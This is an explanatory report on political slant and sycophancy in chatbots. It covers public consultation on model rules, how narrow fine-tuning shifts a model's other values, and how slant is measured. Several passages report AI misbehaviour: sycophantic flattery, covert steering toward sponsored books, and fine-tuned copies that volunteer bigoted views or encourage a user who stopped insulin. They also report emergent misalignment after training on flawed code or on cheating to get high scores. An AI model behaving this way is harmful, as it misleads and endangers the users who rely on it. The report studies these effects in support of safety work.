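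The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that opposed it. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic chatbot. But participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, and they were less willing to use it again, although the evidence for the last difference was weaker.

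The ordinary chatbot also did less harm than most experts expected. It brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, whereas 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The chatbot probably had this effect because its facts and counterarguments outweighed its flattery.

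These results seem to contradict those of Cheng and colleagues because the studies asked people to compare different things. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with criticism, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more of it. People may like a model that takes their side until it becomes useless or embarrassing, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models are already near that point. The subject also matters, since someone deciding how to invest wants to be right, while someone describing a quarrel with a sister may mainly want sympathy.

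If they are correct, competition should stop flattery from growing without limit, but it won't remove the amount that people enjoy. Their comparison with 54 other models from eight companies showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time, which is consistent with this.

The companies' own decisions also provide some support. OpenAI reversed the April 2025 update within days. In December 2025 Altman postponed the company's advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT, as PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep advertisements out of Claude and promoted the decision in television commercials. It evidently thought some customers would pay for an assistant without ads, though it gave up less by making that promise because it earns most of its money from subscriptions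 and business customers.

However, customers can only reward what they notice. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery in April 2025 because it was absurd. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, fewer than one in four people reported any bias when a chatbot actively steered them towards a sponsored book. People who had used a chatbot were also more satisfied than those who had used the search engine. Competition won't correct that kind of influence unless someone other than the customer checks the answers.

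## Public opinion, as backlash and as formal input

People can put pressure on a chatbot's values without being its customers. Someone who has never used Gemini can share a screenshot of a bad answer, and if enough others share it, Google has an embarrassing problem to solve that day. A few developers have also formally consulted the public on which rules a model should follow. Backlash gets quick results, but it comes from whoever happens to be loud. Developers hear from a better cross-section of people through formal consultation, though the participants have little power over the outcome.

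### When one answer goes viral

In February 2024, the month of the outcry over Gemini's images, a user asked Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler. It replied that both were bad and that each person had to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, according to *AI’s Political Architecture*, an essay by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford. But models still had the general problem of distinguishing questions on which reasonable people differ from questions with an obvious answer.

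A company in this position has a reason to fix the answer that drew criticism and leave the underlying tendency alone, since anyone who repeats the famous question will then get a sensible reply. To find out whether Google had also fixed the tendency, someone would have to ask many similar questions about other people.

Complaints are also more likely to cause a backlash if they fit in a screenshot and come from people with an audience. Gemini's answer about Hitler needed no explanation. The Oversight Board found that several models refused to write protest flyers about some governments but not others. That pattern is harder to notice because each refusal looks reasonable on its own.

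A striking answer is also weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. Suppose two models each get a million political questions a day, and one gives an outrageous answer once in 100,000 questions and the other once in a million. The first produces about ten such answers a day and the second about one. Even one is enough for a scandal, and people who see only the screenshots couldn't tell that the first model gives such answers ten times as often.

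Screenshots can leave out the instructions that produced an answer, and even a published test can mislead if its instructions are unusual. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats a *Washington Post* test of ChatGPT and gets similar results with the newspaper's method, which limited answers to 30 words, often only enough for one side. The share of answers giving only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the limit and to 34% without any of the newspaper's system prompt.

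### How Americans perceive slant

Showing many people the same answers gives a fairer picture of what the public objects to. Hall did this in 2025 with Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The subjects included school vouchers, birthright citizenship and transgender rights. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, 2025, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*).

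On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, followed by those of Musk's xAI. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's, which came closest to neutral.

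The team repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025, and this time respondents rated Grok the most left-leaning of all. The *New York Times* had found many of Grok's answers moving to the right that July. Both findings can be true, because the two tests used different questions and a model can move right while remaining left of where Americans put the middle.

Google's result is also surprising, since its image generator had caused one of the largest scandals about "woke AI" a year earlier. Google may have corrected its models after the outcry, or its text answers may never have shared the images' slant. The study has no ratings from before the scandal, so it can't show which explanation is right.

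The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance, and respondents, particularly Republicans, perceived less slant. They rated the neutral answers as higher in quality and were more inclined to trust them. Asked about the death penalty, an Alibaba model without this instruction recommended abolition because human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments on both sides and concluded that there was no widespread consensus. Neutral answers also used more words such as "complex" and "careful".

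In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that respondents had judged unslanted. This is encouraging, given the experiments in which people liked a chatbot that took their side in a personal quarrel. But these respondents were judging answers to someone else's question, and people may be less fair-minded when they argue with a chatbot about their own taxes.

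### When most people share a mistake

Hall suggests that companies could measure how users perceive their models and adjust them accordingly. Whether that would work depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose $s$ is the slant that a well-informed reader would see in an answer, $b$ is an error that all the raters share, and $e_i$ is the individual error of rater $i$. The average rating from $n$ people is then

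$$\bar{s} = s + b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

With more raters, individual errors tend to cancel out, but $b$ stays the same. It would be as large in a survey of ten million people as in a survey of ten thousand.

Suppose crime fell last year, but 70% of the public believes it rose. A model that reports the fall will look slanted to most people. If a developer trains the model to reduce perceived slant, the public's mistake may lead it to answer that experts disagree, which sounds balanced but is false.

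This matters less for the study, because the researchers chose contentious questions with no clear right answer. Hall accepts that neutrality and truth differ, and wants models to lay out the main positions when a question turns on values and to answer plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. A developer could follow this advice by using public ratings as a training target only for the value questions. Someone would still have to decide which questions those are, and many political arguments are about whether a question is one of fact or values. Whether a minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, but people who dislike the evidence will call it a matter of opinion.

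Another reason for caution is that an answer that treats every proposal as uncertain can favour the status quo, as Hall acknowledges. Perceptions of slant also vary with the reader's ideology and the subject, and Westwood called political neutrality "a moving target" at a meeting hosted by the Hoover Institution in March 2025. All the respondents were American, so a model trained on their ratings would apply the American idea of the political centre to users in Denmark and India. Developers can't easily replace the surveys with automatic tests either, because language models' ratings of slant often differ from people's.

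### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried to let the public write the rules for a model, rather than react to finished answers as people do in surveys about slant. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment from recruitment to the trained model.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people completely unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before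 adding one, or on all of them if there were fewer than 30.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers reduced the statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and offensive statements, and also some that training on a constitution couldn't implement, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity.

Software then sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and gave each statement $s$ a score for "group-aware consensus":

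$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Each statement's score is the estimated share of each group that agrees with it, multiplied together. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765, while one with 95% and 50% scores 0.475. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score among the statements they included was 0.723. They merged similar statements and rewrote each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

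The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public version put more weight on objectivity, being easy to understand and the needs of people with disabilities.

The models performed almost equally well in tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the drop was comparatively large for disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public model declined questions of political opinion more often. Huang and colleagues think its emphasis on objectivity explains both behaviors.

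Because the models differed only in their constitutions, this comparison is much stronger evidence of an effect than any story about a viral screenshot. It shows that the public's rules changed the model, but the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle.

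### What OpenAI asked and what it changed

OpenAI used a different method in August 2025. According to *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. It showed them prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible responses, and asked them to rank the responses and explain their choices, rather than write rules or comment on its long specification, the Model Spec.

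OpenAI then had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec, not public approval of the document itself. OpenAI concedes that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that reading, which could have inflated the figure.

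Researchers and a second automated process turned the disagreements into proposed edits, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. One accepted edit concerns political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on any topic, including a particular politician or party. Under this wording, ChatGPT may write a speech for a general audience supporting a named candidate.

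OpenAI did not adopt two of the participants' proposals. Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company rejected tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and postponed erotica until it had done more research and product work. OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* still prohibits campaign messages for individuals or segments of voters, even if a person reviews them before they are sent.

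The refusal on political targeting is easy to defend, because participants judged one response at a time. Someone who sees no harm in a single persuasive letter has not considered a campaign that sends a different one to each of a million voters. But the refusal also shows that the public's preferences counted only where OpenAI's reviewers agreed. An accepted edit does not prove that ChatGPT changed, either. OpenAI has since acknowledged that training can lag behind updates to the document.

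In January 2026 OpenAI published more of the participants' responses in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which includes about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and were given others. They rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

The full collection keeps contradictory criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it under one criterion, and include the relevant Islamic context under another. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and the four for this question do not include the one on Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

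The researchers tested the criteria with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, who ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. When the criteria favoured one answer over another, individual participants agreed a little over 60% of the time, and the crowd's average ranking agreed about 75% of the time. A model trained on such scores would therefore match the group's average preferences better than those of most individual participants.

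### Sixty for, forty against

The way an organiser combines people's views can decide the result. Suppose 100 people rate the rule "write jokes about religion when a user asks" on a scale from −10 to 10. Sixty mildly support it, rating it 3, and forty strongly oppose it, rating it −8. Polis puts the supporters in one group and the opponents in the other.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
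| Majority vote | 60 against 40 | Adopt the rule |
| Agreement across groups | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0, below 0.723 | Leave it out |
| Average rating | (60 × 3 − 40 × 8) / 100 = −1.4 | Leave it out |
| User choice | Each person sets their own chatbot | 60 get jokes and 40 don't |

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that Collective Constitutional AI involves a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because a rule with 60% support could never have passed. Each rule was scored by multiplying together its shares of support in the different groups, and it needed a score of 0.723 to pass. If 60% of everyone agrees, support in at least one group is 60% or less, so the score can't exceed 0.6. With equal support in two groups, a rule needed about 85% in each. The objection is stronger for small minorities. If jokes insult a religion that only 3% of people belong to, the software may not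 identify its members as a separate group, and their votes will hardly affect the score.

Another weakness of requiring agreement across groups is that it leaves the most disputed questions to the developer. The opposite rule, "never write jokes about religion", also scores zero, so the constitution includes neither rule. The developer's other choices then determine how the model responds when a user asks for a joke about religion.

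Unlike the other two calculations, average ratings take strength of feeling into account, but they reward exaggeration. Once the supporters learn how the count works, they can all answer 10 and win. The full CoVal score multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rate 5 gets the same score as one that a single person writes and rates 10.

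Letting users choose a model's values avoids the need for a vote. Participants at the Hoover meeting thought a market of models with different political values was more likely than government-imposed neutrality. They recognised the risk of echo chambers but preferred it to a few companies imposing their beliefs. User choice works well for jokes, because people who dislike them can leave them off, but someone still has to pick the default setting. Choice also can't settle rules that protect other people, since voters who receive targeted propaganda did not choose the sender's settings.

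### Who gets asked, and who decides

The main problem with both exercises is how the participants were selected, not that there were only about a thousand of them. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, even for the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots, but neither company had a random sample of its users. Anthropic's exercise covered one country and left out people unfamiliar with AI, who may still have to live with its effects. OpenAI required participants to read English, and the 18 countries other than the United States averaged only about 37 participants each. That is too few to show what people in Kenya, for example, want or how much they disagree with one another. Both groups were still more varied than the people who can make a screenshot of a chatbot's answer spread widely online.

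Companies also influence the answers by choosing the questions. Participants in the Anthropic experiment could put new statements to a vote, and they voted on far more statements than the researchers had supplied. In OpenAI's case, the company selected both the prompts and the responses. Participants could write their own criteria, but other participants never saw or rated them. OpenAI could easily have improved the process by asking participants about the final proposals. Because it did not, nobody knows whether they would have recognised the edits as what they meant.

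Neither company had to follow the result. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists public feedback as one of several reasons for updates, but staff from across the company approve the final text. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI also said it would be less likely to accept changes to higher-level rules, which users can't override, so the public had the least say over those rules. Backlash is less representative, but it often has more force because a scandal hurts a company's finances and reputation much more than ignoring a survey does.

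A company has good reasons to keep a veto, since it remains responsible for harm its model does and may know of risks that participants can't see in a few sample answers. It could still partly bind itself by announcing before the vote how much support a rule needs, and promising either to adopt every rule that gets that support or to publish its reason for refusing. OpenAI published its reasons for the two refusals in 2025, but it had not set a threshold. Alice Siu of Stanford and Bailey Flanigan of MIT told the Hoover meeting about work that goes further, in which platforms recruit users to make contested decisions in place of executives.

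## How a narrow change in training spreads to other values

Participants in OpenAI's consultation judged one response at a time, and most outside pressure on developers is just as specific. But a model doesn't store its views on each subject separately. When researchers fine-tuned models on one subject, the models' answers on other subjects often changed too. A company that retrains its model to please a minister on taxes could therefore also change the model's answers on policing or climate change, although nobody asked it to.

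### Why opinions move together

People's opinions on different issues tend to be correlated. In the United States, someone who argues for lower taxes on capital is more likely than average to oppose gun control. A model learns these correlations in pretraining, because inferring what kind of person wrote the start of a text helps it predict the rest. Researchers call the model's representation of a kind of person a persona.

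Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on right-leaning answers about tax. The model could learn a narrow rule about tax, or it could rely more on a right-leaning persona that it already has and that comes with views on guns. If $w$ is the weight on that persona and the rest is on a left-leaning one, the probability that the model opposes gun control is

$$P(\text{oppose}) = w\,P(\text{oppose}\mid\text{right}) + (1-w)\,P(\text{oppose}\mid\text{left})$$

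If the right-leaning persona opposes gun control 80% of the time and the left-leaning one 20%, raising the right-leaning persona's weight, $w$, from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the probability that the model opposes gun control from 0.38 to 0.62, even though none of the training examples mentioned guns.

Descriptions of people can change the political positions a model expresses, even without further training. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, covering their roles, backgrounds and interests. The models then answered the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. Their positions shifted with the themes of the descriptions. The largest models covered up to 49% of the test's range of positions, compared with 14% to 35%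 for the smallest.

### The first experiments used partisan answers

Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning a model to lean left or right on one political subject also shifts its answers on others. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of about 6,000 questions on six subjects, including immigration, race and science. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model on about 1,000 answers that leaned the same way on one subject, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

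Much smaller amounts of partisan training data also shifted the model's answers. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality, Llama's score on immigration fell from roughly neutral to about −0.7, on a scale where −1 means every answer leans left. But training on 100 right-leaning answers about the same subject barely changed its immigration score. Mixing 1,000 partisan answers into 52,000 ordinary training examples still shifted the model's answers substantially.

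GPT-4 wrote the training answers and graded the results, so it might have been detecting a partisan writing style instead of partisan views. However, the shifts also appeared on the Political Compass Test, which has its own scoring method. Blumenthal (2024), in *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*, quotes one of the researchers, Kristina Lerman, warning that political parties could use such training to spread their beliefs and companies to undermine regulation.

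A developer could catch most of this by checking its training data for partisan answers. Later studies have therefore tested data that would probably pass such a check.

### Two hundred answers about economics

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) wrote right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the same 200 questions about economics. All the answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and acceptable to content moderation. On what to tax, for example, the right-leaning answer favoured taxing consumption and the left-leaning one capital and wealth. The researchers used keyword filters and manual review to keep other subjects out.

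They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked every copy about ten other subjects. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the replies from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how far each copy moved from the original model on five of those subjects. Negative numbers mean a move to the right.

| Subject | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
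| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Training on the balanced answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right, because it started out further left than those answers. If a developer responds to complaints about its model's economics answers by training it on carefully balanced ones, the model might therefore also become somewhat more conservative on crime.

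Other checks suggest that the shift was political. Answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The result also did not depend on the judge. When the copies had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions, the right-leaning copy picked the left option 23% of the time, the balanced copy 60% and the left-leaning copy 84%.

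The style of the answers mattered as well as their content. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational tone, the shift on criminal justice shrank from −0.32 to −0.11. Some of the spread may have come from the words "left" and "right". When asked which physical direction to take, the original model chose right over left 44.5% of the time, the right-leaning copy 49% and the left-leaning copy 36%.

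The right-leaning copy also gave bigoted answers of a kind that did not appear in its training data. The researchers asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" and had a judge label each reply as extreme or not. The judge labelled 28% of the right-leaning copy's replies as extreme, 1% of the left-leaning copy's and none of the balanced copy's or the original model's.

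Graham and colleagues also used leading prompts, many of which pushed the model towards an extreme view, but these give weaker evidence. On the right-wing prompts, the right-leaning and balanced copies both scored 0.28 for extremity, compared with 0.09 for the original. Fine-tuning on any of these academic answers may have made the model easier to push.

### Workplace advice, finance and music

Few companies would knowingly train a model on one-sided economics, so Graham and colleagues also used data that a business might choose for ordinary reasons. One set had 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the voice of a human resources consultant who stressed diversity and inclusion. In one answer, the consultant warned that bringing everyone back to the office five days a week would burden carers and disabled staff most.

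Those 50 answers moved the model's views on unrelated subjects to the left by an average of 0.15, almost as much as the 200 left-leaning economics answers did (0.17). Two sets of 62 answers to business and finance questions, such as how to set prices or divide an investment portfolio, had roughly three-quarters of the effect of the academic economics sets.

The workplace result is relevant to the US government's purchasing rules because officials have pressed developers hardest on diversity. But Graham and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on workplace advice with the opposite slant, so they can't say how toning down a model's workplace advice would affect its other views.

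The results with music suggest that the model learns to imitate a kind of person more than a party's programme. After training on 100 answers from an imagined conservative country music fan, it gave extreme replies to 51% of the open questions about groups. When trained on the opinions of a snobbish classical music professor, it moved right on personal relationships and slightly left on the environment, as a real professor might.

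### Side effects of teaching a virtue

Developers also train their models to show qualities that nobody would call political, such as curiosity or empathy. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, tested what else changes when a model learns one of them. They chose 15 values:

- personal and social qualities: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, humour, open-mindedness, engagement and personalisation
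- principles: fairness, justice, legality, privacy and discretion
- two harmful values, included for comparison: deception and violence.

The researchers took four public collections of paired answers and had a language model label the values in each answer. For each value, they selected pairs where only one answer expressed it and trained eight open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families to prefer that answer. They also instructed the models to express the value.

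Training a model to express one value usually made it express related values too. Models trained for creativity also expressed innovation, and models trained for justice also expressed fairness. Training for any of the 15 values made the models use more empathetic and validating language. A developer training for open-mindedness or justice could easily overlook this side effect.

Training the models on empathy, honesty or legality also made them refuse harmful requests more often, while training them on deception or violence made them refuse less often. Training on creativity reduced refusals even more than training on deception or violence did. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer that checked only those scores would have missed these effects.

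Arora and colleagues conclude that value training makes models more sycophantic, but validating a user's feelings is not the same as agreeing with a false claim. An earlier experiment that they cite supports their conclusion better. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to be warmer and found that they made more factual errors and were more sycophantic. Arora and colleagues' labels were also noisy, as human annotators saw empathy in only 38% of the answers that the software had labelled as empathetic. And because they measured the side effects with training and instructions combined, their results don't show how much of each effect came from the training.

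### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is an alarming form of this spread, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly in general. In the best-known experiment, which Graham and colleagues summarise, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws. The models then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

Personas may also explain this spread. A careless or malicious person might provide flawed code, and such a person would also give bad advice on other matters. Researchers have found features inside models that correspond to personas and help cause the spread. Soligo and colleagues showed that models learn the broad change more easily than the narrow one.

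In Graham and colleagues' food safety experiment, training on false examples did much more harm than training on slanted ones. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on 100 pseudoscientific answers, such as advice to trust one's senses over a thermometer. They then scored how firmly it corrected users who had dangerous false beliefs. It scored 0.10, compared with 0.74 for the original model. When a user had stopped taking insulin because of "blocked chakras", the copy encouraged the idea. It also gave more extreme political answers on both sides and did much worse at mathematics. Another copy, trained on accurate food safety answers in the tone of a wellness magazine, scored 0.58.

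By July 2026, researchers had reproduced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice and on examples of cheating to get a high score. It appeared in several model families, including models that reason before they answer. It also appeared after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores instead of example answers. But the size of the effect varies a lot. On a scale where lower means worse behaviour, a model fine-tuned on the flawed code scored 66 when asked for its wish, while a model that had only seen such code in its prompt scored 98. When asked how to make a quick buck, the two scored 91 and 90.

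Researchers still disagree about how much these experiments show about commercial training. Minder and colleagues, who developed the tools for detecting traces of narrow fine-tuning, argue that training only on narrow data does not realistically represent a developer's full training process. They recommend mixing ordinary examples into the narrow data.

### Training compared with instructions

Instead of retraining a model, a developer could put an instruction in its system prompt, as xAI did with Grok. This may work better than retraining for a value that the developer can name. In already post-trained models, Arora and colleagues found that an instruction alone raised the average share of answers expressing the intended value from about 3% to between 16% and 54%, depending on the model. Light training alone raised it only to about 4%.

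The effects of instructions may also spread less to other subjects than those of fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues put five of the right-leaning economics answers in the original model's prompt and asked it to continue in the same way on all topics. Its answers on economics moved almost as far right as the fine-tuned copy's. Its answers on criminal justice moved slightly left, although fine-tuning had moved them far to the right. The effect of the left-leaning examples did spread to other subjects, and on criminal justice it was nearly the same as that of fine-tuning. Since GPT-4.1 already leaned left, a few examples may have been enough to strengthen that persona but not to replace it with a right-leaning one.

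However, the effect of an instruction can fade during a conversation. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model vs. User*, using three open models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Each conversation involved a choice between two defensible values, either independence and security or concern for others and personal power. Without instructions, the models tended to favour independence and concern for others.

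The researchers steered each model towards one value, using a system prompt or a direct change to its internal activations, while the user pushed for the same value or the opposite one. When the user pushed against the steering, the value the model initially favoured prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases. It made little difference whether the user or the developer was pushing for that value.

A system prompt often stopped working even when the user and developer agreed. In one set of conversations, both pushed a small Llama model towards valuing power. The model moved that way for three or four turns, then drifted back, and by the seventh turn it again favoured concern for others. Changing the model's activations had a longer-lasting effect, but in some cases it made the model repeat itself until the text was useless.

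These results suggest that a preference from training outlasts an instruction against it, but Liscio and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so they couldn't compare the two directly. They also measured values from the model's activations with a tool that is only moderately accurate, and they didn't check its results against human judgement. Researchers could make a direct comparison by running Graham and colleagues' fine-tuned copies through the same ten-turn conversations.

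A developer under pressure to change a model's answers can use a system prompt or training. A system prompt may stop working in the long conversations where people discuss politics in detail, and training can also change answers that nobody complained about.

### From small experiments to commercial models

In all of these studies, the researchers chose the slant themselves rather than starting from a documented political demand. They trained on between 50 and a few thousand examples, or tens of thousands for some of Arora and colleagues' values. In a commercial model, a few hundred new answers would be mixed into a much larger post-training set, which could dilute their effect.

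The evidence is mixed on whether adding ordinary examples to the training data weakens the shift. When Graham and colleagues added one ordinary example for every economics answer, the right-leaning shift almost disappeared, but about half of the left-leaning shift remained. Chen and colleagues still found a shift with about fifty ordinary examples for every partisan one. They used five times as many slanted answers as Graham and colleagues, a different model and more openly political subjects, any of which could explain the difference.

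The size of the spread also depends on the model and the test. Training Google's open model Gemma 3 on right-leaning economics answers moved the judge's scores to the right by only 0.04, less than training it on balanced answers did (0.06). But when Gemma had to choose between two options, the copy trained on right-leaning answers picked the left-leaning option 21% of the time, compared with 32% for the copy trained on balanced answers.

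On a large set of real opinion poll questions, GPT-4.1's answers were slightly closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans', by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning answers about economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning ones raised it to 0.072. These changes are small even though the model had become willing to volunteer bigoted opinions, so a developer that relied on polls alone could badly underestimate the problem.

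### What to test before and after a change

Suppose a minister complains that a model's answers about the minimum wage are one-sided, and the developer's staff write 200 new ones for fine-tuning. They can preview the effect on other subjects by putting five of the new answers in the system prompt and asking about those subjects. Any shift is a warning, since fine-tuning usually moved GPT-4.1 further in the same direction. If there is no shift, fine-tuning may still cause one, because this preview would have missed the right-leaning copy's change on crime.

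The developer should then train two copies of the model on its usual data. One copy also gets the new answers, and the other gets the old answers to the same 200 questions. Comparing each copy with the current model would show the effect of the whole update, while comparing the copies with each other would show what the new answers contributed. Both comparisons should cover:

- political subjects far from the minimum wage, with both open questions and forced choices
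- neutral questions about different groups of people, to catch extreme views that the model volunteers
- harmful requests and users with dangerous false beliefs
- conversations of ten turns or more, in which the user pushes in either direction.

Staff should decide in advance how large a shift would block the release. Otherwise they will be tempted to accept whatever shift they find, especially if a minister is waiting. They also need to check for shifts in both directions, because after a complaint from one side it is easy to check only whether the model has moved far enough towards that side.

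If the change spreads to other subjects, the developer could rewrite the new answers in the model's normal conversational style or mix in more ordinary examples. It could also add examples that preserve the current answers on crime and other affected subjects, although none of these studies tested that remedy. It would have to repeat all the tests after each attempt, because a fix that stops the spread from a right-leaning change may leave half the spread from a left-leaning one.

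## Measuring political slant and its effect on users

Political slant is a systematic lean in a model's answers towards one political side, relative to a stated baseline. Developers need a way to score slant to tell whether a change to a model has affected it, but different methods can rank the same model very differently. In 2026 the *Washington Post* found Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the most balanced of six models, while the company Vetto placed it last of five for neutrality. The two tests measured different behaviour, so readers need to know the questions and scoring rule behind each score to interpret it.

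### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people, such as the Political Compass Test. The model has to agree or disagree with each statement, for example that it is foolish to be proud of one's country of birth. A basic scoring rule is

$$\text{position} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i a_i$$

where $a_i$ runs from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and $d_i$ is 1 if agreeing with statement $i$ counts as right-wing and −1 if it counts as left-wing. A negative result places the model on the left.

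Questionnaires are easy to repeat, and researchers can compare a model's answers with people's answers to the same statements. In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested several leading models on statements from Denmark's candidate tests, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). Danish politicians answer these statements to help voters compare candidates, so the researchers could judge the models by Danish rather than American politics.

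A weakness of political slant tests is that a model's answers depend on how the tester asks for them. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models answered differently when they could reply freely instead of picking an option, and that small changes in wording also changed their choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) review other studies in which answers changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions or the answer options.

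A model's overall result on a political questionnaire deserves more trust than any single answer, because an average over dozens of statements can stay the same while individual answers flip. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 26 models and three questionnaires, reports that the signs of political alignment were highly stable.

*The Economist* surveyed 25 leading models in mid-2026 using questions from the World Values Survey, which has recorded the morals and beliefs of people in more than 100 countries since 1981. Researchers use these questions to place countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular, and the other from "survival", an emphasis on economic security and safety, to "self-expression", an emphasis on personal freedom. *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes the *Economist* article at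 length, describes most models as more secular and more favourable to personal freedom than the Western democracies closest to them. Grok also scored high on personal freedom but was much less secular than the other models.

The magazine also asked the models questions from the VOTER Survey, a regular poll of the American electorate, because a model's place on that map is not the same as a lean to the left or right. Most leaned left when questioned in English. The Grok models were closer to the centre on economics but as liberal as the others on social issues, and DeepSeek V3.2 was the only socially conservative model.

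The blog blames the models' answers on the liberal academics who, in its view, train them. The survey didn't test what caused the answers, but one result suggests another explanation, the text a model is trained on. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, answered that God is extremely important and that it was "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". A developer's nationality doesn't explain every position either. Tunguz points out in *Godless hippies* that one of Google's models and one from the Chinese Qwen family were next to each other at the self-expression end of the map.

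### Open questions and the *Washington Post* test

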